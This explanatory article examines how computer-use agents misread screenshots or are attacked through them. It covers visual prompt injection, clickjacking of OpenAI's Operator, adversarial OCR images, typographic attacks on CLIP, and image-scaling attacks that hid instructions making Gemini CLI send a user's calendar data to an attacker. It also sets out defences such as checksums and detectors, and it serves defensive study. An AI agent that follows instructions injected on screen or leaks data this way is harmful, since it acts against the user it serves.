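# Attacks and errors in what computer-use agents see on screen

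## How an agent turns a screen into an action

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A program takes a screenshot and sends it with the user's request to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. That text specifies either a click, including its position, or some keystrokes. The program carries out the action and takes another screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

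A computer-use agent chooses its actions mainly from screenshots, so a misleading or misread screenshot can lead to a wrong action. Sometimes an attacker causes the error by planting text on a web page or placing a fake button over a real one. Often the error is accidental, as when small print blurs, a window moves, or the model misreads a digit.

By late 2026 these agents are ordinary commercial products. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of computer use on long tasks, mentions Claude Cowork, OpenAI Codex and the open-source OpenClaw as systems that already operate desktop applications for their users. Developers can also build their own agents with Anthropic's computer use tool, which is available directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or with a comparable tool from OpenAI. How many people use these agents is much harder to tell from their wide availability.

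Agents' measured success depends heavily on how long the tasks are and how they are scored. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5% on an older set of short tasks. In June 2026, the same model completed 20.6% of the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. That was the best result at the time, but the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page has since listed Claude Opus 5 at 44.33%. These figures count only tasks done in full. The benchmark also has a partial score, which is the average fraction of a task's checkpoints that the agent satisfies, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page. The same Opus 5 run has a partial score of 77.67%.

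The highest recent scores include partial credit. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports that the model, which the company released on November 9, 2026, scored 89.3% on part of a newer version of the test, compared with 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Partial credit is a fair measure for some work but probably not for a bank transfer, since a transfer with the right amount, date and reference but the wrong account number could earn most of the credit. Models also fell short in a test of general work rather than screen handling. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

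### One step of the loop

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice for $1,480.00. The invoice is open on the left of the screen, and a web form is open on the right. The form has fields for the supplier's account number and the amount, and two buttons, "Pay" and "Pay all open invoices".

The step begins with a screenshot. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Computer use tool*, the model has no direct connection to the computer. An ordinary program that the developer runs takes the screenshots and moves the mouse for it. A screenshot is a still image, so the model learns of any later change on the screen only from the next screenshot.

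Some agents receive page structure, a machine-readable description of a page or window, along with a screenshot or instead of one. For a web page this is the DOM (document object model), and for a desktop window it is the accessibility tree, which screen readers for blind people also use. In page structure the "Pay" button is an entry with a role and a label, so the model can pick it by name without knowing where it is. OpenAI documents both routes, one with screenshots and mouse actions, the other with page text and a list of controls. Screenshots are more general because they work for any program that draws on a screen.

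Next, a screenshot from a high-resolution monitor usually has to be shrunk, because models accept images only up to a certain size and larger images cost more. The current version of Anthropic's tool rejects an oversized screenshot and leaves the developer's program to shrink it, whereas the previous version accepted the screenshot and shrank it.

The model's input stage cuts the smaller picture into square patches and turns each patch into a visual token, a list of numbers that represents what the patch contains. Providers usually bill for images by the visual token, and Anthropic estimates that one screenshot takes very roughly 1,000 to 1,800 of them. The bookkeeper's request is turned into text tokens, which are pieces of words. Both kinds of token go into a single sequence, the model's context.

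From that sequence the model has to work out what the screen says and where things are. Turning the pixels of "1,480.00" into characters is optical character recognition (OCR), which for decades was done by separate programs. A vision-language model does it internally, so there is usually no transcript to check. Finding the amount field and the "Pay" button is grounding, which means locating the element that an instruction refers to. A model can do well at one and badly at the other, for example by reading a label perfectly but placing the button slightly too far to the left. If print is too small, Claude can ask for a zoomed view of one region at full resolution, but it has no reason to ask if it doesn't notice that a digit is blurred.

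The model now returns an action in a fixed format, such as a left click at a given horizontal and vertical position. It often returns several at once, such as clicking the amount field, typing the amount, clicking "Pay", and taking a screenshot. The program runs them in order and stops if one fails. Batching saves time, but the model sees the screen less often. In the *OSWorld 2.0* tests, Claude Opus 4.8 made about 482 tool calls per task in about 103 turns, an average of four or five calls between sets of results. Because a single batch can complete a multistep action, Anthropic tells developers who want a person to confirm important actions to put the check before each action in the batch.

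The positions in the model's answer refer to the shrunken screenshot. The program converts them into positions on the real display and clicks there. The operating system sends the click to whatever is at that point at that moment, which causes a good deal of trouble because the screen may have changed since the screenshot was taken.

Finally, the program takes the next screenshot so that the model can check what happened. Anthropic says Claude sometimes carries on as if an action had succeeded without checking, and suggests explicitly instructing it to check after each step. In *OSWorld 2.0*, recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of every model's activity. In one of its tasks, which is similar to the invoice example, the agent files an expense claim after reading the rules on account codes and comparing the bank charges, but the claim can still contain wrong fields or lack documents.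 With a payment, the money may be gone before the mistake appears in a screenshot.

### Commands and content in one context

The model receives the bookkeeper's request and the text of the invoice in the same sequence of tokens. This allows prompt injection, an attack in which the model follows an outsider's text in its context as if it were an instruction from the user. If that text appears on the screen, the attack is called a visual prompt injection.

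In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C compares prompt injection to a similar problem with databases. An attacker typed a database command into a field meant for a name, and the database ran it. Programmers solved this by passing the command and the name separately, so that the database can never interpret the name as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and that calculation has no separate categories for instructions and data. Developers can train a model to put the user's instructions first, or they can mark outside text as data, but David C regards both as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology lacks, and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

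This argument is about guarantees, and results can still differ widely in practice. The program returns a screenshot to the model as the result of a tool call, with a label that hints at its source by setting it apart from the user's message, and training can teach a model to give such material less authority. But the label is itself part of the input, and the trained response to it can fail. The label also covers the screenshot as a whole, so the bookkeeper's own notes, the supplier's invoice and a stranger's advertisement all reach the model as patches of one image, with nothing to show who wrote what. Anthropic has trained Claude to resist injections and runs classifiers over the screenshots, but it still warns that instructions on web pages or in images might override the user's.

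The agent needs the amount and account number on the invoice to make the payment, so telling it to ignore everything on the screen would not work. OpenAI's rule is that text in a page or document cannot grant permission or override what the user asked for. That rule is sensible, but it does not cover a false account number, which overrides no instruction and appears exactly where the agent has every reason to look for the real one.

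### Four places where the picture can mislead

The screen may show wrong information. An attacker who can alter the invoice, or put a notice beside it, can make the screen show an account number of the attacker's choosing. An outdated supplier record can also show a wrong number, without any attack. In both cases the agent reads and clicks correctly but enters a number that isn't the supplier's. An attacker may need to control only a small part of the screen. In *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*, a Microsoft study, Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) list tooltips, banners and manipulated interface elements as possible carriers for an attack. They also note that filters that clean incoming text don't process words that arrive as pixels.

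Resizing a correct screenshot can introduce errors. The decimal point in "1,480.00" may be only a pixel or two wide, and shrinking can blend it into the white around it, so the agent may enter 148000. An attacker can cause the same kind of error on purpose with an image-scaling attack. Shrinking follows a fixed rule about which pixels to keep or mix, and someone who knows the rule can prepare an image that shows one figure at full size and another when smaller. Either error is hard to catch because the bookkeeper supervising the agent sees a correct invoice on the monitor, while the model receives the shrunken version.

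An agent can misread an accurate screenshot. The form has two buttons that begin with the same word, and Anthropic lists visually similar elements nearby and ambiguous instructions as the likely reasons when Claude clicks the wrong thing entirely. So the agent may choose "Pay all open invoices" because it confuses the two buttons. It may also choose it because an advertisement next to the form contains an adversarial patch, an image region whose pixels an attacker computed to push the model towards that output. Planted instructions fit about equally well under wrong reading and wrong screen, because the attacker puts them on the page but they do their harm when the model takes them for a command.

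Lastly, the model may choose the right button but the click may land on something else. If the developer's program doesn't convert coordinates from the small screenshot to the large display, every click is off in the same direction. The page can also move. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, a promotional pop-up drifts across a booking site, and by the time the agent clicks the close button it saw in the screenshot, the button is elsewhere. An attacker can also choose what lies under the click. Jones and colleagues built a page that placed a harmless-looking button for entering a blog exactly over a hidden form, and when OpenAI's Operator agent clicked it, the click triggered a simulated payment. OpenAI has since added mitigations. The Microsoft team blames the delay between looking and clicking, but a hidden form under a motionless button works without any delay, and this trick, known as clickjacking,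 was used against people long before agents existed. Where delay is the problem, checking again helps. A sample program from OpenAI rechecks the control's position just before clicking and doesn't click if the control has moved.

An activity log may not show whether a failure was an attack or an error, because both can leave the same record of a click at some position and a few typed digits. In an attack, however, somebody chose the outcome. A misread digit in an account number will often produce a number that doesn't exist, so the bank returns the payment, whereas an attacker supplies a number that works. An error rate measured in ordinary use is also a poor guide to safety under attack. Most firms can tolerate a fault that occurs once in a thousand invoices, but an attacker who finds the invoice that triggers it can send that invoice every time.

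Attacks and misreadings share only some remedies. Sharper screenshots reduce misreading but also make planted text easier for the agent to read. When an agent pays a bill for a bookkeeper, checking the account number against the bookkeeper's own records before sending the money would catch a wrong number whether an attacker planted it or the agent misread it.

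## Character recognition and the text an agent reads, 2018 to 2026

Researchers were attacking optical character recognition (OCR) years before models operated computers. In 2018, companies used OCR programs to enter data from scanned documents, read licence plates and prepare text for other software. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (Song and Shmatikov, 2018) showed that an attacker could choose the text such a program would output.

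Their target was Tesseract, a popular open-source OCR program. Its neural network reads a line at a time, so the reading of each letter depends on its neighbours, and pasting in a doctored image of a single letter doesn't work. Song and Shmatikov altered the image of the whole line instead. They started from a clean image x and had a computer search for an altered image x′ that made this sum as small as possible:

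c · L(f(x′), t′) + ‖x − x′‖²

In the first term, f(x′) is the network's output for the altered image and t′ is the text the attacker wants. The penalty L falls as the network becomes more likely to produce t′. The second term grows with the change in the pixels, which keeps the alteration small, and c sets the balance between the two terms.

Researchers altered images of words so that Tesseract, a character recognition program, would read them as their opposites. They tested 120 pairs of opposites, such as "hire" and "fire", in 16 font styles. Tesseract returned the opposite word at least 90% of the time in 14 of the styles, and 79% of the time in plain Courier, the lowest rate. The method also worked on details in whole documents. In one email, Tesseract read the date of a dinner as Thursday, May 21 instead of Tuesday, May 19, and the length of a visit as 50 minutes instead of 5, although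 a person would still read the original. Software that used Tesseract's output had no way to detect the changes. The accuracy of a program that judged whether film reviews were positive fell from 100% to 5% when it worked from Tesseract's reading of altered images.

The attack had two serious limits. It required full access to the OCR program's internals, which Tesseract's developers had published. It also rarely survived printing, because alterations strong enough to survive usually made Tesseract reject the image as too noisy. The second limit matters less for agents, because a screenshot copies pixels exactly, at least until the image is shrunk.

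Three years later, researchers at OpenAI described a much simpler attack, the typographic attack, which needs only pen and paper. It worked on CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied units inside CLIP that respond to an idea whether it appears as a picture or in writing. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes one unit that responds both to piggy banks and to a string of dollar signs, so dollar signs on a photo of a dog could make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod" as an iPod. CLIP read the note correctly but gave it more weight than the apple.

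The weakness persisted in models after CLIP. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites SCAM, a later benchmark in which misleading labels lowered accuracy by an average of 26% across 99 vision-language models. *QuISE* (2026) follows the same research through to visual prompt injection.

### Agents with a separate reader

Many screen agents of 2023 and 2024 used small specialised models to read the screen. An OCR program found and read the text, a detector found the icons, and a large language model decided what to do. *Systematic Categorization, Construction and Evaluation of New Attacks* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared several such agents for phones. VisionTasker turned the screen into a written description for its language model to work from. MobileAgent's model received the screenshot itself, but it only named the text to tap, such as "Chrome", and the OCR program supplied the position.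 In both designs, the next stage received a recognition error as an ordinary word or position, with nothing to mark it as doubtful.

Yang and colleagues exploited this with an altered app icon. Suppose a user has installed the attacker's app and asks the agent to open the Chrome browser. The agent takes a screenshot of the home screen, and the OCR program first marks every region that contains text, then reads each marked region separately. The program would not mark a picture without text, so the attackers put a short, normal-looking piece of text in the icon. They adjusted the icon's pixels so that the program kept marking the region but read it as "Chrome". The agent now has two places on the screen with that name, and it may tap the wrong one. The attack never succeeded when the researchers targeted only one of the OCR program's two steps.

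On screenshots from a public collection of phone tasks, the computed attack led MobileAgent to choose the attacker's app in 38.30% of attempts. Pasting the readable word "Chrome" into the icon worked almost as often, in 35.16% of attempts. The computed version requires access to the OCR program's internals, and its advantage is mainly that it is harder to notice. In a smaller trial on real and virtual phones, the pasted word fooled MobileAgent in 83.33% of attempts. The attack succeeded 80% of the time with the icon on the left of the screen and 40% with it on the right, because it works best when the OCR program lists the false name before the real one.

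The attack mostly failed against two other agents. AppAgent numbers every clickable element on the screenshot and has its model pick a number, and the pasted name never misled it. SeeClick, which uses one model trained to find elements on the whole screen, was misled in 2.04% of attempts on the public collection. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to MobileAgent's OCR program, which reads a cropped piece of text without its surroundings. They say a model that sees the whole screen can tell an app's name from a word inside its icon.

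### Errors in direct reading

A model that reads pixels directly avoids the handover, but the language patterns it has learned influence its reading. These patterns help it read a smudged word in a sentence but make it less accurate when the correct spelling is an unlikely one.

Look-alike characters have long caused errors in character recognition. *Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier Verification of Visually Similar Characters* (2026) attributes 41.2% of the recognition failures of conventional OCR engines to visual similarity and another 23.9% to confusion between numbers and letters. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), Lee, Ak and colleagues tested how vision-language models handle such characters. They made 1,455 pages in English, Chinese and Korean and altered about 5% of the characters. In some versions they replaced letters with similar ones, and in others they scrambled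 the letters inside words or put in random ones. The print was small but sharp, so all of it was legible. They then had 15 systems transcribe the pages.

The table shows results for five of the systems. The English and Korean figures are word error rates, which are the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words on the page. The Chinese figures use characters instead of words.

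| System | Unaltered English | Unaltered Korean | Unaltered Chinese | Increase with look-alike letters, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.34% | 4.85% | 0.77% | 0.23 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.40% | 8.23% | 3.80% | 1.98 points |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.30% | 6.99% | 2.47% | 3.04 points |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 1.38% | 18.60% | 4.82% | 6.77 points |
| Tesseract | 0.31% | 40.10% | 5.53% | 0.72 points |

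Most of these systems have similar accuracy on clean English, so ordinary reading tests don't reveal the problem. Some of the added errors were silent corrections, in which the system restored a scrambled word's normal spelling. These made up 24% of GPT-5.4 mini's mistakes on scrambled words and 59% of those made by olmOCR-2, a model specialised in documents. Tesseract and Gemini 3 Flash never made such corrections. GPT-5.4 mini made mistakes on only 3.4% of the scrambled words.

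Scrambling some words on a page also made models misread the words left unaltered. Qwen3-VL-4B misread 0.40% of words on clean pages, but 2.93% of the unaltered words on pages with scrambled ones. Model size made little difference within the Qwen3.5 family, where scrambling added 1.48 percentage points of error at 4 billion parameters and 1.44 at 27 billion. Gemini 3 Flash, a general model, nearly avoided the problem, so training probably matters more than size. Telling two smaller models not to correct anything cut the added errors by roughly 30 to 50%, but both then made slightly more mistakes on clean pages.

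Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, found much the same in printed editions of Ancient Greek and Arabic. When they altered characters, all five open-weight models they tested departed further from the printed text than the conventional OCR systems did. OpenAI still warns in its guide to image input that its models may perform worse on non-Latin alphabets, such as Japanese and Korean, and on small or rotated text.

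An image may not contain enough detail to make small print legible. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* (2026) notes that small fields such as email addresses and phone numbers tend to degrade first when an image shrinks. Faint text can be lost in the same way, although attackers also use it for instructions that people overlook. When a character is illegible, a model often fills in something plausible instead of leaving a gap as a careful reader would.

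*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models leave out characters they can't read, using 400 questions about blurred or partly covered identity cards, receipts and other documents. A model earned credit for reproducing the legible characters and for omitting those that nobody could make out. GPT-4o scored 30%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 27% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 35%. These models date from early 2025 or before. The scores probably exaggerate the problem, because the test required models to sort characters by legibility, which is an unusual way to answer, and GPT-4o got only 23% even for the clear characters. A small model that He and colleagues trained for the task reached 58%, so models can learn to omit illegible characters, at least to some extent.

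### Numbers and codes

Silent correction may be less of a risk for account numbers, because there is no familiar word to correct them to. Lee and colleagues tested part of this idea by asking Qwen3-VL-4B to read one highlighted word at a time. The model restored the original spelling in 6.0% of cases with look-alike letters, and never when all the letters were random. But a model can misread a random string without correcting it to anything. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) reports that models that read real words accurately fail on meaningless strings.

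Lee and colleagues also tested systems on 150 real documents containing ten-character product codes. They scored each system by F1, which combines the share of codes it found with the share of its answers that were right. Qwen3.5-4B scored 94% when it read the page images directly, while InternVL3.5-4B scored 47% and Qwen3-VL-4B scored 35%. When a separate OCR system transcribed the page first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked out the codes, the scores ranged from 74% to 99%. These results don't isolate the effect of using separate OCR, so they don't show that agents should return to it. The models that read the images directly were all small, while the two-stage systems also used a much stronger model.

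Errors with numbers also occur on clean pages. The examples in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) include an extra digit that makes a software timeout ten times longer and a pressure value that is off by six orders of magnitude. In another example, the model gives the skill "Prototyping" the neighbouring skill's score of 90 instead of the 92 shown on its own card. These are selected cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur.

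*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how inexact reading affects an agent's success over a whole task. In its experiments, agents received tool results as images instead of text. In customer-service tasks, success rates stayed within about two percentage points of those with text. In software repair, where one wrong character can break a program, they fell by 9 to 10 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, and did not change for Kimi-K2.6. One wrong character can also make an invoice payment wrong, but no compiler will report the error.

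### One misread digit in a payment

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent has to pay an invoice that shows the supplier's account number in small print. The model reads an 8 as a 3 and types the wrong number into the form. The next screenshot shows that number in large, clear type, and the model reads it correctly. Checking after each step, as Anthropic recommends, confirms only that the form contains what the agent typed. If the agent then records the payment in the accounts, it will probably reuse the number already in its context, so the form, the confirmation page and the accounts will all match. Only the invoice shows the correct number, and the agent has no particular reason to look at it again.

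A second reading at higher resolution could catch the error. OpenAI describes a procedure in which the model first locates the field, a program crops that region from the original image, and the model reads the crop in a separate request. This works well if the first error came from shrinking the image, but it helps less with a blurred scan, where the model may make the same guess twice. The second request should also leave out the first answer so that it doesn't influence the new reading. Even a simple length check is useful. In OpenAI's example, the instructions describe a seven-digit number but the final reading has a letter and eight digits, so one of them must be wrong.

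A checksum is more dependable where the number has one. An IBAN, the account number format common in Europe, contains two check digits. To test an IBAN, a program moves the first four characters to the end, converts the letters to numbers and divides the resulting number by 97. A valid IBAN leaves a remainder of 1. Misreading one digit raises or lowers the number being divided by k × 10ᵖ, where k is from 1 to 9 and p depends on the digit's place. Since 97 is prime and divides neither k nor any power of ten, the remainder always changes. The test therefore catches every single-digit error, if the developer's program or the bank runs it before the money is sent. American account numbers have no common check digit, and no checksum helps against an attacker who supplies a valid account.

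If the invoice is a web page or a PDF with selectable text, an ordinary program can extract the account number without reading any pixels and compare it with what the agent typed. This check takes the fewest resources of these and would catch nearly any misreading, but a scanned invoice often has no text to extract. It also can't detect whether someone has changed the number on the invoice itself.

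An agent can check the prices it reads on an invoice using the invoice's own arithmetic in place of a checksum. Suppose the lines are $620.00, $540.00 and $320.00, and the agent misreads the total of $1,480.00 as $1,430.00, which is $50 less than the sum of the lines. *TableVision* (2026) explains that one wrong digit always produces a difference of a single digit followed by zeros, which gives the place and size of the error. Here a tens digit is off by five. None of the lines has a tens digit of five or more, so one misread digit cannot have made any of them $50 too high, and the error must be in the total. The check can miss two errors that cancel out. If two misreadings fall in the same decimal place of two different lines, and every wrong digit is equally likely, they cancel about 7% of the time. If an invoice has only one line and no separate total, the agent would have to rely on the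 page text or a second reading.

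## Images that change their content when shrunk, 2019 to 2026

An image-scaling attack uses an image that shows one thing at full size and another when shrunk. Such attacks date from a 2017 preprint, *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*. In *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019), Xiao, Chen and colleagues described an automatic way to make these images, including a picture of a sheep that became a wolf when shrunk. Image-recognition models at that time accepted only one small size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so programs had to shrink almost every picture.

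### The attack as an optimisation problem

The attacker starts with a source image S, which people should see, and a smaller target image T, which the model should receive. The task is to find the smallest change Δ to the source that makes its shrunken version match the target:

minimise ‖Δ‖₂ subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε · M

Here "scale" is the resizing method, and S + Δ is the attack image. ‖Δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so a small value means the attack image still looks like the source. The left side of the condition is the largest difference at any pixel between the shrunken image and the target. M is the highest possible pixel value, usually 255, and ε sets the tolerance. Xiao and colleagues used an ε of 0.01, which allows each pixel to differ from the target by up to about 2.5 brightness levels.

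This formula contains no neural network, unlike the one for Song and Shmatikov's attack on Tesseract. The attacker needs to know only the resizing method and the final size. Common methods shrink an image first horizontally and then vertically, and each step multiplies it by a fixed matrix, so scale(X) = L · X · R. Given L and R, a standard solver can find Δ one column or row at a time.

With nearest-neighbour resizing, a small change to an image is enough to alter its shrunken version, because the method copies one pixel from each block and ignores the others. Shrinking by four in each direction keeps one pixel in 16. Suppose an attacker takes a white block of four by four pixels and blackens only the pixel that the method will copy. The block still looks almost white at full size, but it shrinks to a single black pixel. Repeating this along the strokes of a digit makes the digit black in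 the small image and a faint tint in the large one.

Two other common methods, bilinear and bicubic resizing, average neighbouring pixels. Bilinear uses a square of two by two pixels, while bicubic uses four by four and gives the nearest ones the most weight. Area resizing averages the whole block equally. The table shows how much an attacker must darken the white block to make it shrink to black. The figures are calculated for the versions of these methods in OpenCV, a widely used image library.

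| Method | Pixels that count | Average pixel value of the altered block (white = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 of 16 | 94% |
| Bilinear | The middle 4 | 75% |
| Bicubic | All 16, but mainly the middle 4 | 82% |
| Area | All 16 equally | 0% |

Bicubic resizing is easier to attack here than bilinear, although it uses more pixels. It gives some of the outer pixels negative weights, so white pixels there darken the result, and the attacker only needs to turn the middle four pixels dark grey rather than black.

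Xiao and colleagues found that the default resizing methods in three popular machine-learning frameworks, Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, were vulnerable. They also attacked image-recognition services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, whose resizing methods were secret. They worked out the methods by testing every combination of 100 likely sizes and six likely versions of the resizing methods. Each test image held four combinations, so 150 images covered them all within minutes. They then made 935 attack images from pictures that contained no sheep. The services from Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent classified every one as a sheep or goat. Microsoft's service was less consistent, but it tagged more than 60% of the images "sheep" with over 90% confidence. All four companies acknowledged the problem, and the three Chinese companies said they were working on a fix.

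Cropping or filtering an image before shrinking it can spoil the hidden picture, unless the attacker knows about that step and allows for it. The attack also works only if shrinking discards enough pixels to leave room for the hidden picture. People can notice the dark dots on a white background, so a plain white invoice would hide the picture less well than a photograph or a dark banner.

### The cause and the repair

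Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the weakness to two numbers. One is the shrinking factor β, which is 4 in the toy case. The other is the window width σ, the number of pixels in each direction that the method combines into one output pixel. If both are the same horizontally and vertically, the share r of source pixels that affect the result satisfies

r ≤ (σ / β)²

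When the scaling ratio β is larger than the window width σ, the resizing method skips some pixels, and the attacker can leave those unchanged to preserve the original picture. Submitting a larger image raises β, so more pixels can stay unchanged. OpenCV and TensorFlow used fixed windows of two pixels for bilinear resizing and four for bicubic, however much the image shrank. Pillow, another common library, widened its windows in proportion to β for every method except nearest-neighbour.

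This difference had a large effect in a test with 36 people. When the factor was above 5, participants did not notice the hidden picture in most of the images made for OpenCV and TensorFlow. They always noticed it in images made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, because the attack had to change so many pixels. Area resizing also did well against attacks that the researchers designed for it. Those attacks still produced the hidden picture after shrinking, but overwrote so much of the source image that the hidden picture was visible at full size every time.

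For systems that have to keep a vulnerable resizing method, Quiring and colleagues built a filter that runs before resizing. It replaces each pixel that the method will use with the median of the surrounding pixels that the method won't use. An attacker then has to change about half of those surrounding pixels to control the result. In tests with a recognition model, the filter restored the original classification of at least 99.6% of the attack images and changed the classification of at most about 1% of ordinary images. Participants noticed traces left by attacks designed to defeat the filter in the vast majority of cases.

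An attacker may also want to change only part of an image, such as the account number on an invoice. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) found in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* that their detectors still performed well when an attack altered only small parts of an image. This is encouraging for screenshots, where an attacker usually controls one region, although they tested image files rather than screenshots.

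These repairs work against attacks that hide a picture in the few pixels that most affect the shrunken image, but they don't remove ordinary faint text. Pale grey letters on a white background stay pale grey after area resizing, and a model may still read them.

### Hidden instructions in products in 2025

Newer models accept images of many sizes, but the software around them often still shrinks large ones. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits published *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which used this shrinking to deliver hidden instructions. The attacks worked on Google's Gemini CLI (a command-line assistant), Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's AI agent. Trail of Bits gave no success rates.

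The researchers first had to identify each system's resizing method, because two libraries can implement bicubic resizing differently and an image made for one may fail with the other. They used test images with checkerboards, concentric circles, bands and slanted edges. Each method distorts these patterns in its own way, for example by blurring an edge or adding a faint halo, and the distortions were usually enough to identify it. They then hid text in the dark areas of pictures and released Anamorpher, an open-source tool for making such images.

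In the main demonstration, a user gave Gemini CLI a harmless-looking picture. After shrinking, the picture contained instructions that led the assistant to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address through Zapier, a service that connects AI systems to other programs. The attack required the user to supply the attacker's picture and Gemini CLI to shrink it without showing a preview. The assistant also needed access to the calendar and a way to send email, and it had to be able to use these tools without asking the user first. The default configuration for the Zapier connection allowed this by marking all its tools as trusted.

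Google's reply is known only second-hand, from a summary by AllMind AI, which covers market news. According to the summary, Google acknowledged the research but regarded the problem as a risk for users who manually disable safeguards, not as a flaw in the default product. This is compatible with Trail of Bits' account if the trusted setting was Zapier's default and not Google's. But a user who accepts a connector's default settings may not realise that doing so turns off a safeguard.

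Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking them, and advises against relying on the least vulnerable resizing method. If a system must shrink images, it should show the user exactly what the model receives. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original picture, so users couldn't see the hidden text. Trail of Bits considers confirmation before sensitive actions the strongest defence, since it also helps against injections that don't involve resizing.

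A later study provides weaker support for the attack. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) repeatedly altered images based on Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses. It reports success in 87 of 100 trials with one search method and 91 of 100 with another, although its abstract gives 84.5%. The study used only 20 images and one model. Success rates were also similar for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing, between 86% and 92%, which is surprising because the attack should depend on which pixels each method uses. Some successes may have come from noise that confused the model rather than from hidden content that appeared after shrinking.

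### From image files to screenshots

In the Trail of Bits attacks, the system shrank only the attacker's image. With a screenshot agent, the browser first draws that image at some size and position on the screen, and the agent's program then shrinks the entire screen. None of the studies above tested a pixel-level attack under these conditions, so how well one would work can only be inferred.

The first obstacle is that the browser may resize the image, which would probably destroy a pattern made for the later step. The attacker could target the browser's resizing instead, and Xiao and colleagues reported that their sheep image had a deceptive effect in several browsers. But with that approach, the hidden picture would also appear on the monitor, where the bookkeeper could see it.

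If the browser draws the image at its original size, the attack still depends on where the image sits on the screen. In the toy case, the black pixel must fall where the resizing method takes its sample. If the bookkeeper scrolls by one pixel, the method copies a white pixel and the hidden digit disappears. An image at a random position would line up only one time in 16. Averaging methods should be less sensitive to position, but a shift would still change the weights the attacker planned for.

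The shrinking factor is also small on most screens. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) recommends screenshots of 1280 by 720 pixels as a starting point for most of the models it covers. Shrinking to that size reduces a screenshot of a full HD screen (1920 pixels wide) by a factor of 1.5 and one of a 4K screen (3840 pixels wide) by a factor of 3. At a factor of 1.5, OpenCV's bilinear method skips no pixels, and nearest-neighbour uses 44% of them, which is probably too many to alter unnoticed. At a factor of 3, nearest-neighbour uses only 11%, so of these combinations, a 4K screen with nearest-neighbour is the most exposed. Both factors are well below 5, the level above which most participants in the 2020 test missed the hidden picture.

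An attacker may be able to guess the downscaling factor, since a web page can read the screen size and many developers probably use the recommended screenshot size. An unsure attacker could prepare for several factors at once. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) includes an image that turns into two completely different pictures at two sizes, and Xiao and colleagues' test images held a separate picture for each of four settings. Each additional setting needs its own pixels or its own part of the image, so hiding everything becomes harder.

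*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to a screenshot, though with another kind of image. An image generator built words into the broad light and dark areas of busy scenes, such as a snowy forest. Shrinking these images removes the fine texture and makes the words easier to read. An attack counted as a success if a model reported the words in the smaller version but not at 512 by 512 pixels. The average success rate across four commercial models was 58.75% at 64 by 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128 and 5.60% at 336.

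A 512-pixel image on a full HD screen would be about 341 pixels wide in a 1280-pixel screenshot, which is close to the size that gave the 5.60% result. The screen would have to be 10,240 pixels wide for the image to shrink to 64 pixels.

Zhao and colleagues also placed these images on a web page in a 1920 by 1080 pixel browser window. Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden words in 67.67% of runs, compared with 37.33% in the baseline. It took an action the attacker wanted in 4.00% of runs, compared with 2.33% in the baseline, and GPT-4o did so in 3.67%, compared with 1.67%. With 300 test cases, the differences in actions amount to five runs for Gemini and six for GPT-4o, and could be due to chance. The task also told the agents to look for hidden text, which an ordinary user wouldn't do. So the study provides little evidence that such images can control a screen agent.

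Area resizing lowered the success of these images only from 68% to 67% in a separate test, because the words consist of broad areas that survive averaging. This supports Trail of Bits' warning about relying on the resizing method. A detector called ScaleGuard was more effective. It compares the full-size image with nine smaller versions and rejects the image if text appears consistently in the small versions but not in the large one. ScaleGuard reduced success from 61.4% to 24.3% on 70 attack images and rejected none of 70 clean ones. When the attackers adapted their images to it, it reduced success from 42.5% to 15.0%. However, each check requires ten readings of the image, so an agent that takes a hundred screenshots per task would need a thousand readings to check them all.

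For now, image-scaling attacks are probably more dangerous to agents that open image files or attachments directly than to agents that see the same images in screenshots. An attacker also does not need them when nobody is watching the screen, and can then use readable text, which worked almost as well as computed pixels in Yang and colleagues' phone tests.
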